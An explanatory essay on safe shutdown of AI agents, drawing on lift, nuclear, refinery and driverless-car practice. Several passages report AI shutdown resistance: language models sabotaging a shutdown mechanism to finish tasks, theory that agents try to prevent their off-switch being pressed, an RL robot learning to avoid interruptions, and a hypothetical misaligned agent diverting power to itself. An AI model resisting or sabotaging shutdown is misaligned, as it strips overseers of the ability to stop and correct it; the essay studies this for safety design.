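# Whether autonomous AI agents need a two-tier safe-shutdown fallback after interruption

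## What it takes to stop an autonomous system safely

Safe shutdown means stopping a running system without harming people, property or data. It has long been a concern in machinery, transport and power generation, and it now matters for artificial intelligence because companies deploy AI agents. These are systems built around a language model that carry out multi-step tasks, such as paying invoices or editing software, with little human supervision. Halting such a system does not necessarily make the situation safe, just as stopping a passenger lift between floors leaves people trapped inside.

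If the power fails while a lift is between floors, the car does not fall, but the people inside are stuck. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which sets safety requirements for lifts, requires a device that prevents free fall, works independently of the ropes, and can stop a fully loaded car without injuring the people inside. The doors must stay shut and locked where people could fall into the shaft. The directive also requires enough ventilation for a long stoppage, emergency lighting, a two-way link to a rescue service, and a means of getting trapped people out. The lighting and the link must work without the normal power supply for long enough to allow a rescue.

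The lift case illustrates the basic terms. The power cut is an *interruption*, meaning any event that stops a system before it has finished its task. For software, this may be a human stop command, a timeout, a crash, a lost connection or withdrawn access. A *fallback* is what the system, or something outside it, does after an interruption to keep harm low. The lift's fallback includes both the brake and the rescue crew. While the car hangs on its brake, it is in a *controlled state*, in which the hazard is contained for a limited time, provided something keeps working or someone acts before the time runs out. Once the passengers are on the landing and the lift is out of service, the system has reached a *safe end state*, which stays safe for a long time with little or no further action (nuclear standards call it the safe state). Being between floors is a *hazardous intermediate condition*,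 a state between the start and end of a task, or of a shutdown, in which stopping leaves people, property or data exposed to harm.

Even in a lift, the right response depends on the type of interruption. A falling car has to stop at once. If the machine room overheats, the directive requires the lift to complete the movement in progress and refuse new commands. In a fire, rescue teams must be able to take control and keep certain lifts from stopping at certain levels, so that the doors don't open onto a burning floor.

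Engineers call a design *fail-safe* when a failure by itself leads to the safe condition. In a truck with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a serious leak applies them. This works because a truck at rest is usually safe and stopping it this way takes no power or computer. An airliner at cruising height has no such safe condition. Switching off its flight controls would not make it safer, because someone or something has to fly it until it is on the ground. Designers therefore make its essential functions *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep working through a failure. For instance, three units may compute the same result, and the system discards any result that differs from the other two. The lift needs both kinds of design. Its brake is fail-safe, while its intercom and emergency lights must keep working during the power cut that sets the brake. Any controlled state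 has some similar need, since it lasts only as long as something keeps working or help is on its way.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent has no single moving part that a brake could stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law organises the halting of dangerous systems, starts from the difference between the model and the program around it. The model only proposes actions. If its task is to send an email, it produces a request in text, and nothing happens until a program with access to the email account carries the request out. In practice several programs share this work: an orchestrator that calls the model repeatedly, connectors that pass its requests to tools such as a browser or a payment service, and the services themselves. *Credentials*, the passwords and digital keys for each account, give these programs access. The agent's actions leave *external effects*, which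 are changes outside the agent itself, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file.

A *stop control* is a function that pauses, cancels or times out an agent's run, or holds an action until a person approves it. It acts on one part of the system, and the others may carry on. For example, an agent might be renewing 500 subscriptions. It charges each customer through a payment provider, enters the charge in the company's accounts and emails a receipt. An operator stops the agent just after the provider charges customer 212.

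If the stop reaches only the model, no new requests appear, but the program may still hold several it has already accepted. If the stop ends the program, the payment provider still has any requests it received just before. Revoking the payment credential blocks further charges, but a receipt service with its own key can keep sending emails. None of these measures helps customer 212, who has paid but does not appear in the accounts, and a refund may even require the credential that was revoked.

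Perez makes the general point that someone can halt an agentic system at several sites, but a halt at one site does not stop the whole system, and effects already produced elsewhere persist. The problem grows when agents pass work to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large networks of agents, calls for any stop mechanism to track every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated. It also calls for a safe procedure for resuming if the interruption proves unwarranted.

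The physical effects of an agent's actions can last for days after it is stopped. In one hypothetical scenario from Perez, a misaligned agent in charge of energy allocation diverts power to its own computation and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and the population has no other supply while capacity slowly returns.

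### Does the agent accept the stop?

Researchers studying AI shutdown have mostly examined whether an agent will let people stop it. In an early attempt in 2015, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed extra rewards meant to offset the bias that a single interruption can give an agent, and Nate Soares and colleagues used the idea in a paper that year. Armstrong then studied repeated interruptions with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives 0.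 Trips outside are then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody wanted this result, which arises because the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of its task.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A function *I* determines when an interruption should begin, and a number *θ* between 0 and 1 limits how often it takes effect. With probability *θ* × *I*, the agent follows an interruption policy, which is the behaviour forced on it during the interruption. Otherwise it follows its ordinary policy. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite all the interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as well as if no interruption would ever come again.

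Whether an algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by the reward it brings plus the value of the *best* next action. A forced action therefore does not distort the estimate, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the next action *actually taken*, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid interruptions. A small change to the update makes Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing the forced action with one drawn from the agent's ordinary policy. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment.

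The guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa require a finite environment and an agent that can get from any state to any other and keeps exploring all of them. *θ* must start below 1 and approach it over time to leave room for exploration, so early in training pressing the button sometimes does nothing. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily meet the standard.

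Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility has to hold for *any* interruption policy. They suggest stepping back from a cliff or stopping all motion, but their theorem applies equally to a policy that parks the robot on a railway line. It covers what the agent learns from interruptions, not whether they leave anyone safe. They recognized this gap in their conclusion, which mentions scheduled interruptions, say every night at 2 a.m., for which an agent should prepare its current tasks so that the break does them little harm. They thought this might need "a completely different solution".

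Researchers still dispute whether agents will accept shutdown. Perez recounts experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, first published in 2025, in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs. He adds that the situations were artificial and that nobody knows the real-world rate. Elliott Thornley has proved that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that a theorem about an agent nobody has asked to shut down does not settle how the agent behaves after a request, because an agent that cares about human preferences would learn something from the request.

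Even when an agent complies with an instruction to stop, the result can be unsafe. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### What condition is the world in afterwards?

*Human Control* (2023) describes the shutdown problem as a causal chain: the AI's earlier decisions, the human's command, the AI's decision whether to obey, the shutdown, and the outcome for the human. Obedience and shutdown are separate links, and shutdown includes any subagents. Work on whether agents accept a stop concentrates on the link between command and obedience, while this second question concerns the last link, from the shutdown to its outcome.

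One recent solution to the first question explicitly relies on an answer to the second. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how to score an agent's options so that it never gains by evading a shutdown command. A fixed bonus for compliance must exceed anything the agent could gain by carrying on, and no finite bonus is big enough when the number of tasks is unlimited. An infinite bonus also fails, because the total is infinite whether the task result is good or bad, so the agent can no longer tell useful work from useless work. The paper therefore ranks options lexically, comparing them first on compliance and then on task value only if they are equal on compliance.

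Benavoli and colleagues regard "shut down when told" as clear enough for this treatment, provided that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". In their example, a qualified pilot can take over when an aircraft's autopilot switches off, and without a pilot other means must bring the system to a fail-safe state. They present this condition as the only thing left to ensure, which may be fair for aviation. But much of the practical difficulty lies in meeting it. The subscription agent has no pilot to take over, and the formal model treats shutdown as a variable that is either on or off, so it cannot represent a system that is only partly shut down.

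Some guidance now defines interruptibility to include reversing what an agent has done. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, when necessary, reverting its effects. This leaves open how to reverse an action such as sending an email.

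### Two tiers or an immediate halt

A *two-tier fallback* handles an interruption in two steps. The first tier brings the system into a controlled state, in which the agent starts no new external effects, anything that must keep running continues, and someone knows how long the system can stay in that state. The second tier brings the system to a safe end state, in which every half-finished effect has been completed, undone or made up for by a *compensating action*, which is a new action such as refunding a charge that can't be erased.

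A two-tier fallback must meet two conditions to be more than a slow stop. The first tier must work without relying on the second, so that the system stays contained if the clean-up fails. The controlled state must also last longer than the second tier takes, or someone must be able to extend it. The lift rule similarly requires emergency power to last as long as a rescue takes.

The alternative to a two-tier fallback is the *immediate halt*, a single tier that cuts everything off at once and treats whatever results as the end state. Perez cites a machinery standard that distinguishes an immediate removal of power (stop category 0) from a controlled stop followed by removal of power (category 1). The controlled stop is gentler, but it also has only one tier, with no holding condition in which people can look at the situation and decide what to do next. Perez's own reform has two layers, but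 they divide the problem differently. One secures the power to stop a system, and the other prepares for a stop that fails or comes too late. The second layer includes repairing harm, so it partly overlaps with the fallback's second tier.

An immediate halt is quick, has few parts that can break, and requires nothing from the agent. It is enough for an agent that only reads documents and drafts a summary, because that task can be stopped safely at any point. It becomes a problem when a task has points where stopping is unsafe.

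Even people who design tests disagree about how an agent should behave at such a point. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, defines an "interruption failure" as continuing queued or state-changing work after a stop signal, in settings that include medication dispensing and laboratory automation. The agent may hold, cancel queued work, save a checkpoint and write a status summary, which is close to a first tier. The lift directive requires an overheating lift to finish the movement in progress, which the framework would forbid. The stricter rule is a poor fit for a half-finished transfer between two accounts, but it suits an agent that operators have reason to distrust, because a runaway agent would also carry on with its current step.

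The second tier requires that a person or system still have access after the stop. The agent has the most information about its unfinished work, but the evidence on whether it can be relied on to clean up is discouraging. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six strong models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request midway. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions and failed to reconcile the changes they had already made with what the user now wanted. Those agents were cooperative and had a user on hand to correct them. If an operator stopped an agent because it was making wrong payments, leaving the clean-up to that agent would mean trusting it to make more payments.

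## Nuclear reactors and chemical plants: stopped is not yet safe

Engineers used two-step shutdowns long before AI agents existed. Reactor designers distinguish a controlled state from a safe state because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safety standards many national regulators follow, defines both states. They apply after a disturbance that designers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as losing the normal electricity supply, or after a rarer and more severe accident.

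According to IAEA (2022), a plant in a controlled state can maintain its fundamental safety functions for a time "sufficient to implement provisions to reach a safe state". These functions are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining radioactive material. In a safe state, the reactor is also subcritical, meaning the chain reaction can't sustain itself, and the plant can keep the functions "stable for a long time".

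| | Controlled state | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | No separate condition | Reactor must be subcritical |
| Fundamental safety functions | Plant can ensure them | Plant can ensure them and keep them stable |
| Duration | Long enough to carry out the move to a safe state | A long time |
| What must be possible next | Reaching a safe state | Nothing further |

Both columns list the same safety functions, so a controlled state doesn't allow weaker protection, even temporarily. A plant that can't cool its fuel is in neither state. The two states differ mainly in how long the plant must be able to maintain them. The definition of a controlled state doesn't specify a number of hours because the time needed depends on the next step.

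The IAEA applies both terms at the design stage. Before a plant is built, its designers work through hypothetical failures and show that it could reach each state, so operators do not have to work out during an accident what counts as safe. The agency's definition of a safety system also lists safe shutdown of the reactor and removal of residual heat as separate purposes, and it includes the equipment that supplies power, cooling and lubrication as part of the system.

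### Heat that no switch turns off

When a uranium nucleus splits, it leaves two smaller nuclei, which are often unstable. These decay over seconds, days or years, and each decay releases heat. Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it, but they have no effect on this *decay heat*.

The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation for it in the 1940s. A common form is:

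P(t) = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term in the brackets describes a reactor that had run forever. The second corrects for the decaying material that a real reactor did not have time to build up.

Suppose a reactor has run steadily for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, at 3,000 megawatts (MW) of thermal power. One minute after shutdown, the first term is 0.441 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference, 0.409, by 0.0622 gives 2.5% of full power, or about 76 MW. The same steps give the other rows.

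| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 76 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW |

These figures are rough because textbooks differ on the constant and more detailed methods give somewhat higher values at these times, but the scale is right. The 13 MW still produced a day after shutdown can boil away about 6 kilograms per second of water already at boiling point, or about 500 tonnes a day.

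Without the correction term, the time since shutdown has to grow 32-fold for the decay heat to halve. Waiting helps a great deal in the first hour and much less after that, so a plant has to keep removing heat for weeks rather than just wait for the danger to pass.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the station off from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started and cooling continued. The three reactors were then in a controlled state, and operators were working towards cold shutdown, in which the cooling water stays below its boiling point at atmospheric pressure.

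About fifty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded generators and electrical switchboards. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating current, and Units 1 and 2 also lost the battery power that ran their instruments and valves. Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps, but operators could no longer properly monitor or control the valves it depended on. The reactor's fuel began to melt within hours.

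Unit 3 lasted longer because its batteries survived. Pumps driven by the reactor's steam kept supplying water, and operators switched off less important equipment to conserve battery power. Early on 13 March they stopped the steam-driven pump to switch to a diesel-driven fire pump, which could inject water only when the reactor's pressure was low. Operators had to open relief valves to lower the pressure, but the batteries had become too weak to open them. The reactor went without water for nearly seven hours.

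Fuel melted in all three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. The Japanese government announced in December that the damaged reactors had reached a cold shutdown condition. Units 5 and 6 were already shut down for inspection but still held fuel. They avoided meltdowns because a single air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 kept working and operators used it to power both units. Both reached cold shutdown on 20 March.

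The automatic shutdown worked in every reactor that needed it. The station had plenty of spare generators, but most of them, or the switchboards they fed, stood where one wave could reach them. Unit 3 is the most useful case for the two-tier question. Its operators had a working holding arrangement and a plan for the next stage, but they had not secured battery power for the few minutes needed to switch between them.

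### Safe states that need constant control

Outside the nuclear industry, engineers often use "safe state" for both conditions. IEC 61508, a general International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic safety systems, defines a safe state as one in which safety is achieved. A note to the definition adds that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states exist only while the equipment is under continuous control, whether briefly or indefinitely. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants such as refineries, and adds that a state that is safe against one hazard may make another more likely.

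A plant may need intermediate states, as in a chemical reactor where two liquids release heat as they combine. Closing the feed valve stops the inflow, but the liquids already inside keep reacting. Without stirring and cooling, the mixture can develop hot spots and run out of control, so both must continue until the reaction finishes and workers can drain the vessel. While they continue, the reactor is safe in the sense of IEC 61508 and in what nuclear terminology calls a controlled state, but a power cut would soon make it unsafe.

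The same double meaning appears in AI law. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to halt them "in a safe state", and Perez observes that such rules rarely specify what counts as one. A developer could read the phrase as a state that stays safe for ten minutes under supervision or as one that stays safe indefinitely.

Process plants often leave the first response to a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves that moves the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far, the logic unit closes the feed valve and opens a vent. These systems are usually fail-safe, so losing power or signal has the same effect, although Perez points out that this is common industry practice and not a requirement of IEC 61511. Fail-safe design suits a feed valve, which a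 spring can close without electricity, but a pump that must keep cooling the plant through such a loss has to be fail-operational.

A safety system of this kind responds only to conditions that someone foresaw and that its sensors can detect. Where a plant relies on people to respond to an alarm, they can also misread it. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed a series of high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensate problem, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. Safety controllers also run software, so attackers can target them. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers built it to reprogram the controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

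Machinery involves the same choice on a smaller scale. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, which is right for a level conveyor belt that friction halts within a short distance. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power, which suits a large centrifuge that would coast for minutes without its motor to brake it. Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on, as when a machine tool pauses with a heavy vertical slide that its motor has to hold up.

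Category 2 is the closest of the three to a controlled state, but the standard doesn't allow it for an emergency stop. That makes sense, since the emergency may cause the power to fail. A designer who needs the slide to stay up in an emergency therefore has to add a mechanical brake that holds without electricity.

### The explosion at Husky Superior

On 26 April 2018, a unit at the Husky Superior refinery in Wisconsin exploded while operators were shutting it down for planned maintenance. The refinery shut the unit down only about once every five years, and the operator at the control board had never done it before. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) attributes the explosion to air that leaked into vessels full of flammable vapour.

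The unit was a fluid catalytic cracker, which uses a powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. The catalyst circulates between a reactor, where it meets the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns off the carbon that has built up on it. Oil vapour flows from the reactor to a tall column and then to a group of vessels called the gas concentration unit, which together separate it into products. Air and flammable vapour are therefore in connected equipment, and in normal operation only a controlled balance of pressures keeps them apart.

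While the unit runs, the regenerator's pressure stays about 3 pounds per square inch (psi) above the reactor's, and the weight of catalyst above the connecting valves helps keep everything flowing in the right direction. A shutdown upsets this balance because the catalyst drains away. UOP, which licensed the technology, therefore instructs refineries to reverse the pressures. Operators fill the reactor with steam and lower the regenerator's pressure to about 2 psi below the reactor's. The steam then pushes outwards on both sides and forms a barrier between air and oil vapour. A small flow of gas such as methane through the column sweeps out any oxygen that gets past the steam.

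The steam barrier has to hold for several hours while the regenerator cools from about 1,250 to 300 degrees Fahrenheit and operators drain and flush the column. Workers then insert a solid metal plate between the reactor and the column. Until then, the unit is only in a controlled state, because the barrier works only while steam flows at the right pressure. The plate works without steam or supervision, and once workers have also emptied and flushed the vessels, the unit is close to a safe end state.

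Operators at Husky Superior followed a written procedure that incorrectly called for keeping the regenerator's pressure a couple of psi above the reactor's, when it should have been below.

The board operator stopped the oil feed at about 5:40 a.m. By 5:48 he had sent commands to close both valves between the reactor and the regenerator. One still showed as 2% open, so colleagues went out and tightened it by hand. Just before 6:00 he reduced the steam, again as the procedure required, and by 6:16 the instruments showed no catalyst left in the reactor. For almost all of the next four hours, the regenerator's pressure was higher than the reactor's, by up to 10 psi. Air passed through the valve into the reactor and on to the column. From there, a compressor that was still running pushed it into the gas concentration unit.

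A possible early sign came sometime before 8:00, when the excess oxygen at four boilers elsewhere in the refinery rose from its usual 3% to as much as 6%. The boilers burned gas from a system that the cracking unit fed into, and the CSB found no other unusual work that morning that could have changed the gas. A technician checked the oxygen analysers, the readings settled by 8:30, and nobody connected the rise with the shutdown.

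Shortly after 9:00 the operators switched off the main air blower and waited for the regenerator to cool, with a smaller blower still running. They expected to be ready to install the metal plate around noon. At 9:58 two vessels in the gas concentration unit exploded. Oxygen had built up inside them and reacted with deposits that ignite on contact with air. An employee who was in the control room told investigators that nothing had looked wrong with that part of the plant before the explosion.

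The explosion and fire injured 36 people but killed nobody, according to Yersiz's (2023) presentation of the findings, *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery*. Metal fragments flew up to 1,200 feet. One punctured a storage tank, and about 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt spread through the refinery and later caught fire. The city evacuated 2,507 residents, partly because the refinery also stored highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The acid tank was closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank but was not damaged.

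Three safeguards could have kept the air and vapour apart: a steam barrier, the flow of gas through the column, and valves in good condition. Husky Superior lacked a steam barrier and didn't purge the column properly, which left only the valves. Even new valves of this type leak slightly when closed, because their parts need room to expand in the heat, and five years of use had badly eroded one of the refinery's valves. The control system automatically closed the valves if the pressure difference across them fell too low, but this could add little that morning because the operators had already closed them.

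The operators at Husky Superior knew about a 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. A similar unit there was idling when preparations for maintenance disturbed its steam barrier, and oil vapour flowed back to the air side and exploded in an electrical dust filter. To avoid a repeat, the board operator at Husky Superior switched off the dust filter before anything else and kept the pressure in the column low so that vapour couldn't flow backwards. He told investigators that he would rather err on the side of caution than try to keep the pressures in perfect balance. But the wide pressure margin drove air in the opposite direction, and the refinery's staff had not recognised that this could happen.

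No process engineer, licensor or outside consultant had checked the refinery's procedure for at least 25 years. Recent changes to reduce the venting of vapour to the open air had made oxygen even more likely to collect. The CSB's recommendations include the steam barrier and the gas flow, monitoring to make sure oxygen can't build up in the column, and practice on a simulator. The board also notes that most safeguards in such a shutdown depend on people following instructions, which is weaker protection than equipment that works by design.

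An immediate halt wasn't an option at Husky Superior, because cutting everything off at 5:40 would have left only leaky valves between the hot catalyst and vessels full of vapour. But the staged shutdown was the dangerous part. People run a plant every day and shut it down once in five years, so the steps meant to make it safe are the ones they know least well. A clean-up routine for an AI agent would have the same weakness if it ran only after rare failures.

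### What a controlled state has to provide

Both industries expect a controlled state to last for a known time. For a reactor, engineers can calculate this from the decay heat and the water available. If the 3,000 MW reactor described above is cooled by boiling off 1,000 tonnes of water from the end of the first day, the water lasts roughly two and a half days, so operators know how long they have to arrange longer-lasting cooling. A half-finished payment run has no comparable formula, because its time limit depends on outside deadlines, such as the date the company closes its accounts or the hour a payment provider sends its next batch. Someone has to look up these deadlines before the agent starts, because there may be no time after a stop.

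The controlled state also needs support that survives whatever caused the stop. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope overnight. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked out, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. As Perez recounts, regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

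The firefighters had dealt correctly with the fire, but they had no way to see that the burning locomotive was also holding the train in place. An operator who shuts down a misbehaving agent's server could make the same mistake if a program on that server is also holding back a queue of payments. The lesson of Triton is that independence has to cover control as well as power, because an attacker who can reprogram the safety controllers can disable both the stop and the holding arrangement.

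Finally, a stopped system needs a workable route to the safe end state. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may meet the industry's definition of a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition", and still need someone to move it. At Fukushima's Unit 3 and at Husky Superior, people knew what state they wanted to reach next, but ran into trouble while trying to reach it. The route therefore needs its own resources, set aside before the stop and tested in practice. Before turning off the working pump at Unit 3, operators would have needed to reserve enough battery power to open the relief valves.

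## Driverless cars: stopping in the lane and getting out of the way

A stopped car's danger comes mostly from the traffic around it, rather than from inside it as with a reactor after shutdown. The same stop can therefore be harmless in a side street and deadly on a motorway. The car industry uses the term *minimal risk condition* for both.

### What the term requires

The term comes from J3016, a document by the engineering body SAE International that defines terms for driving automation. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that drives the car. Its *operational design domain* is the roads, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. J3016 also sorts systems into levels. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help when it can't continue.

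J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), also known as ISO 23793-1, adopts this definition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) used an earlier J3016 definition that referred only to "a condition" and did not require the vehicle to be stationary.

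The British Standards Institution (BSI) changed its definition in a similar way, according to the version history in its *Minimal risk condition* (2023). In January 2020 the term meant a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it meant a stable, stopped condition that *reduces* the risk of a crash. The January definition was demanding but hard to check, because a tester would have to compare the vehicle's state with every other state it could have reached. A tester can check the June definition by seeing whether the vehicle has stopped and stays stopped, but a vehicle can meet that definition in a very dangerous place.

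Later versions still involve a stop, but since March 2022 the aim has been to reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss", which could include harm from blocking an ambulance. BSI also notes that the right way to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

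*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. The risk need not be the lowest possible, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope. In nuclear terms, a minimal risk condition is at best a controlled state.

### Can a stop in the traffic lane count?

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that people confuse two meanings of "minimal risk condition". In an article for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, he separates the *attainable* condition, the best state the car can reach given everything that has gone wrong, from the *expected* one, which a working driving system should reach in the same car on the same road. A fault elsewhere in the car can lower the expected standard, but a fault in the driving system cannot.

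He gives three examples, all with level 4 systems. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable. In the third example, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the driving system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed even if it responded well to losing its sensors.

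Smith argues that level 4 has no real content without this distinction. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can reach, a system that can only stop in its current lane always reaches it and qualifies as level 4. But a system that stops in its lane when the human doesn't respond has long been the standard example of level 3. He therefore proposes, as a minimum requirement, that the car stop outside an active traffic lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

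Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Under his minimum requirement, a developer still could not lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply.

### How a car chooses where to stop

ISO 23793-1 uses the term *minimal risk manoeuvre* for how the car brings itself to a stop. It divides these manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder, and sets detailed requirements for the two simplest types, both of which are stops in the lane. The standard gives principles for choosing between manoeuvres but leaves the algorithm to the developer. The choice depends largely on which of the car's systems still work.

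| Manoeuvre | Where the car stops | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | Ahead on its current course | Braking, and enough control to keep the car stable |
| In-lane stop (type 2) | In its lane, following any bend | Braking, steering and a way to locate the lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | Outside the traffic lane | All of these, plus a reliable view of the space beside the car |

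A car that loses its side sensors can still follow its lane, but it can't check that the shoulder is empty. If it also loses sight of the lane markings, it may be able to use a digital map or a crash barrier to work out where the lane runs. If that fails too, it can only stop in a straight line.

Weak brakes make steering more important. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that slows by 3 metres per second every second stops in about 67 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). If it goes straight while the road bends with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 4.4 metres to the side, more than the width of a typical lane. With half the braking force, it needs 133 metres and ends up more than 17 metres to the side. A straight stop that is acceptable with good brakes can therefore put a car with weak brakes into oncoming traffic.

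ISO aims for the safest stop the car can achieve, which may not be the quickest. The manoeuvre can change type partway through, and it may break traffic rules if that lowers the risk. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal operation automatically. After the car stops, a separate function called standstill management keeps it in place. If the driving system is too badly damaged to do any of this, a simpler function in the vehicle itself, the *failure mitigation strategy*, brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

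The standard does not cover how a system detects a failure or decides to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. It also treats a pause in response to changed conditions as ordinary driving, not a minimal risk manoeuvre, if the car stays within its operational design domain.

### The case for a hierarchy

A developer whose car can stop in several ways has to decide which ones are good enough. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) approaches this decision through the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer can limit that argument to the operational design domain only if the car has some way to avoid operating outside it. When a storm arrives or a sensor fails, the car can do this by entering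 a minimal risk condition.

No single minimal risk condition suits every fault. A car that always headed for a parking area would have no fallback for a serious steering failure, while one that always stopped in its lane would block the road over a minor fault. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match different degrees of degradation. According to Kröger and Brettin's (2026) summary in *Automated vehicles*, the hierarchy ranks conditions by how restrictive they are. Whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often cars make such manoeuvres, how risky the stopping place is, and how quickly the situation is resolved.

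A rough way to combine these three factors is to multiply them:

expected harm per day ≈ number of stops per day × risk per minute in that place × average minutes until the car is cleared

Developers cannot rank stopping places by risk without knowing how long cars will stay in them. Suppose a minute in a traffic lane carries 20 times the risk of a minute on the shoulder. A 2-minute lane stop then carries the same risk as a 40-minute shoulder stop, while a 40-minute lane stop carries 20 times as much. This calculation leaves out the risk of the manoeuvre to reach the stopping place, which can be the larger part of the total.

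### Leaving the minimal risk condition

Most research and regulation cover only what happens until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin examine what happens next for privately owned cars. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, including a failed power supply, fog, lost radio contact and passengers grabbing the controls. Once the car has stopped, a remote operator must choose whether to leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place at reduced capability.

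Whether the car should stay or move depends on the road as well as the fault. There is a strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane, where the difference in speed between it and other traffic is greatest, but moving it is also dangerous. The operator's connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may not expect it to start again. Speeds are lower in towns, and the operator usually has time to arrange a recovery for a car on the shoulder. Sometimes both staying and moving are unacceptably risky.

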